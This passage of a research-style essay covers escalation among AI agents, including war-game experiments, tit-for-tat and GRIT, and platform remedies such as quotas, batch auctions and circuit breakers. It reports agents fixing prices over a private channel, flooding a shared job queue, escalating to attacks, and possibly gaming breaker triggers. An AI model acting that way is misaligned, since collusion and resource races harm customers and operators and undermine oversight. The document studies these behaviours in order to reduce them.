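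One agent's restraint achieves less in a larger group. With three agents whose reactions are 0.3, one can stop the runaway by cutting its own below about 0.17. With four, one agent can't stop it even by ignoring its rivals, because the other three are enough to sustain the runaway.

### Asking for restraint

The most direct evidence on instructions comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, in which Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' war game. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations from a neutral start. In some games they varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, and in others they added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran ten games for each version.

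| Version | Average escalation score | Change | Score on last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | | 11.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% | Not given |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% | 6.7 |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% | Not given |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% | 6.5 |

The de-escalation prompt was an instruction for each nation to include private thoughts about de-escalation strategies in its response. It cut violent actions by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear ones. A summary of expert advice on escalation reduced the average score by only 8%.

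These are large effects for such small changes, but they don't show that the nations reacted less to one another. Suppose that, before a new prompt, an agent's average response is 3.6 when its rival's last move scored 2, and 5.2 when it scored 6. Afterwards the averages are 1.6 and 3.2. The agent is milder in both cases because the prompt has reduced its grievance term, but its reaction coefficient is still 0.4.

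The scores also still rose over the 14 days. In Richardson's equations, a weaker reaction reduces later levels by a larger share than earlier ones, because each round of reaction builds on the last. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt reduced the average score by 57% but the last day's by only 41%, which is the opposite pattern. This looks more like a prompt whose influence wore off, though ten games are too few to be sure.

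Low temperature could even strengthen an agent's reaction to escalation. An agent might attack 30% of the time when its rival is calm and 55% when its rival escalates. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always takes its most likely option, so this agent would never attack a calm rival and always attack an escalating one. It would score lower in a peaceful game, but the gap between its two attack rates would grow from 25 percentage points to 100.

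All eight nations received the same treatment, so the experiment also can't show what happens when only one holds back. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended crises suggest that showing restraint can lead to defeat when a rival doesn't. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game didn't measure whether nations achieved their goals.

### Forgiveness and small concessions

Game theorists have worked out how much restraint an agent can safely show in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strict tit-for-tat players can fall into long feuds after one of them defects by mistake or, as Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat* points out, misreads a friendly move as a betrayal. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied the generous version of tit-for-tat.

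With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit-for-tat should forgive one defection in three. A player who defects once against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 points. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the defector, who is cooperating again, earns 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3 points. If the chance of forgiveness is q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which equals the gain of 2 when q is one third. With any more forgiveness, a player could gain by defecting occasionally.

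At that level of generosity, each mistake leads to an average of three defections, including the first. If 1% of moves go wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players. But an opponent that always defects earns about 2.33 against a generous player, who gets only 0.67. Against a strict tit-for-tat player, each side gets about 1.

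In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 computer simulation, strategies close to constant defection spread first, then one close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and the generous version of tit-for-tat took over only after that. Generous tit-for-tat therefore seems to do best once tougher players have removed the worst exploiters. Sigmund told Discover that people should avoid being too tolerant or too intolerant.

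Generosity limits a feud after a mistake, but two sides that are already hostile need a way to start calming down. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed one called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). According to a Macmillan textbook, one side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes one or more small concessions while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the other side responds in kind, the first can make further concessions.

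Whether a concession can end a runaway depends on the grievances. In the earlier example with grievances of −1, two agents race without limit if each starts above 10 units. If both are at 12 and one unilaterally drops to 7, their average falls to 9.5, and both eventually disarm. If the grievances are positive, the same concession only delays the runaway.

Experiments on people give mixed support to the plan's requirement to retaliate. In one, a participant penalized a simulated opponent, which retaliated at some level or not at all, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had received a penalty equal to their own cooperated more at first than those who had received one of 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, possibly because the opponent never punished anyone who took advantage of its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did about as well as one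 that had retaliated equally.

*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) used a design that testers could easily adapt for AI agents. Each of 96 people faced a simulated player that cooperated half the time in the first ten trials. In the next block, it either carried on as before or announced and followed a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last block, it always cooperated with everyone, so comparing the groups there shows whether the conciliatory strategy had a lasting effect. Lindskold also varied whether people moved before, after or at the same time as the simulated player, which changes how exposed they are to betrayal.

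### Channels and verified limits

Agents can't announce a concession without some way to communicate. Communication helped Anthropic's coding agents reach truces, but sellers in Anthropic's pricing game used a private channel to fix prices. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing free-form messages with structured ones, which leave fewer ways to collude. Structured messages may also make it harder to negotiate a truce in a situation the designers didn't foresee.

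Closing the channel doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, in which profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. A channel that the operator can read therefore seems better than none, as long as the operator watches prices as well as messages.

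Rivals may not trust each other's promises, which is why arms-control treaties include verification. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so experts built equipment that could distinguish their warheads by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can establish whether an AI system will behave dangerously. They consider confidence-building measures instead of formal limits, with countries sharing information about their military AI to reduce mistrust.

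Verification is much easier when both agents run on a third party's platform. The operator can count processes and requests without knowing anything about the models, and can enforce a limit directly. Military agents from two different countries have no such operator.

### Rate limits, batches and breakers

Competitors can exploit agents that voluntarily limit themselves. Reid and colleagues argue that a company whose agents respect a shared resource will soon lose out to companies whose agents don't. They recommend that the platform impose quotas, rationing or prices on everyone.

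Charging for requests can limit escalation as fatigue does, by giving each escalation a cost. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests in one run for 117 jobs. If each job had been worth $1 and each request had cost a hundredth of a cent, the agents would have paid $240 for $117 worth of work. A price helps only if the agents' instructions give them a reason to save money. A quota works even if they don't care about cost, but they may still race up to the limit, each using its full allowance.

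Batch auctions remove much of the reward for being fast. An exchange could collect orders for 100 milliseconds and process them together instead of one by one. A trader who is 3 milliseconds faster would then benefit from that speed only when news arrived in a 3-millisecond window near the end of the batch, or about 3% of the time. Orders would wait an average of 50 milliseconds. Few people would notice this delay, but it could matter to a trader trying to withdraw an outdated offer.

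A job queue could do something similar by collecting requests for a minute, then holding a lottery with one ticket per agent. Polling faster would not improve the odds of winning, but registering extra agents would. On Moltbook, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The operator would need to issue tickets by owner, or the race would shift from sending requests to creating identities.

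A circuit breaker can interrupt a race that is already under way. Reid and colleagues recommend several levels, from slowing the agents down to pausing the whole system. They also suggest hiding the triggers for breakers on shared resources so that agents can't game them. Secrecy might also keep agents from rushing to act before a pause they see coming, since Chupilkin's agents always ended up attacking when they knew how long the game would last.

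A pause achieves little unless levels fall during it. Suppose a breaker blocks all new escalation for 5 time units once each agent in the runaway example has reached 50. If the agents' existing scripts keep running and hold levels at 50, the race resumes from there. If levels instead decay at the usual rate, they fall to about 4 and take about 14 more time units to return to 50. A breaker should therefore also stop existing attack scripts and restore locked accounts.

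Pauses can also hurt a defender, because an attacker outside the system may not have to obey them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a capability of 0.35 eventually declines against a defender with prevention of 1. If a breaker stops the defender from adding prevention for one time unit, the attacker's capability grows to about 0.39 and prevention falls to about 0.82. The attacker then wins, even though the defender has started adding prevention again. Reid and colleagues also recommend mandatory delays between a decision and the transaction, to give people time to intervene. In cyber defence, such a delay should apply to counterattacks but not to patching a weakness or changing a stolen password.

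### Testing a remedy

To find out whether a remedy has weakened the reaction, testers should estimate the coefficients by replay before and after introducing it, using the same saved situations both times. The results will show whether the remedy changed reaction, fatigue or the constant push to escalate. Only a change in reaction or fatigue can turn a runaway into a race that settles.

Such a test takes many runs. Suppose the agent's responses have a standard deviation of 2 points and the rival's two possible moves are 4 points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reaction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.4, testers would need about 200 replays of each move with the remedy and 200 of each without it, or 800 in all. A bigger gap between the moves would reduce this number.

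To measure the effect of a remedy that works through timing, such as a delay or a circuit breaker, testers should start many full runs from the same saved state and apply the remedy in half of them. Replaying a single turn can't capture this effect. They should then compare the two halves on the growth factor, the harshest action and how quickly escalation returns after a pause. Longer runs would also show whether a prompt loses its influence over time.

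Testers should also try a remedy against a rival that tries to exploit it. They could pair the restrained agent with a script that escalates whenever it meets no resistance, and record how much of its own task the agent still completes. They should repeat the measurements with the mix of agents expected in real use. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in a mixed society than among copies of themselves, so a remedy that reduces escalation between two copies may not work when either one interacts with different agents.
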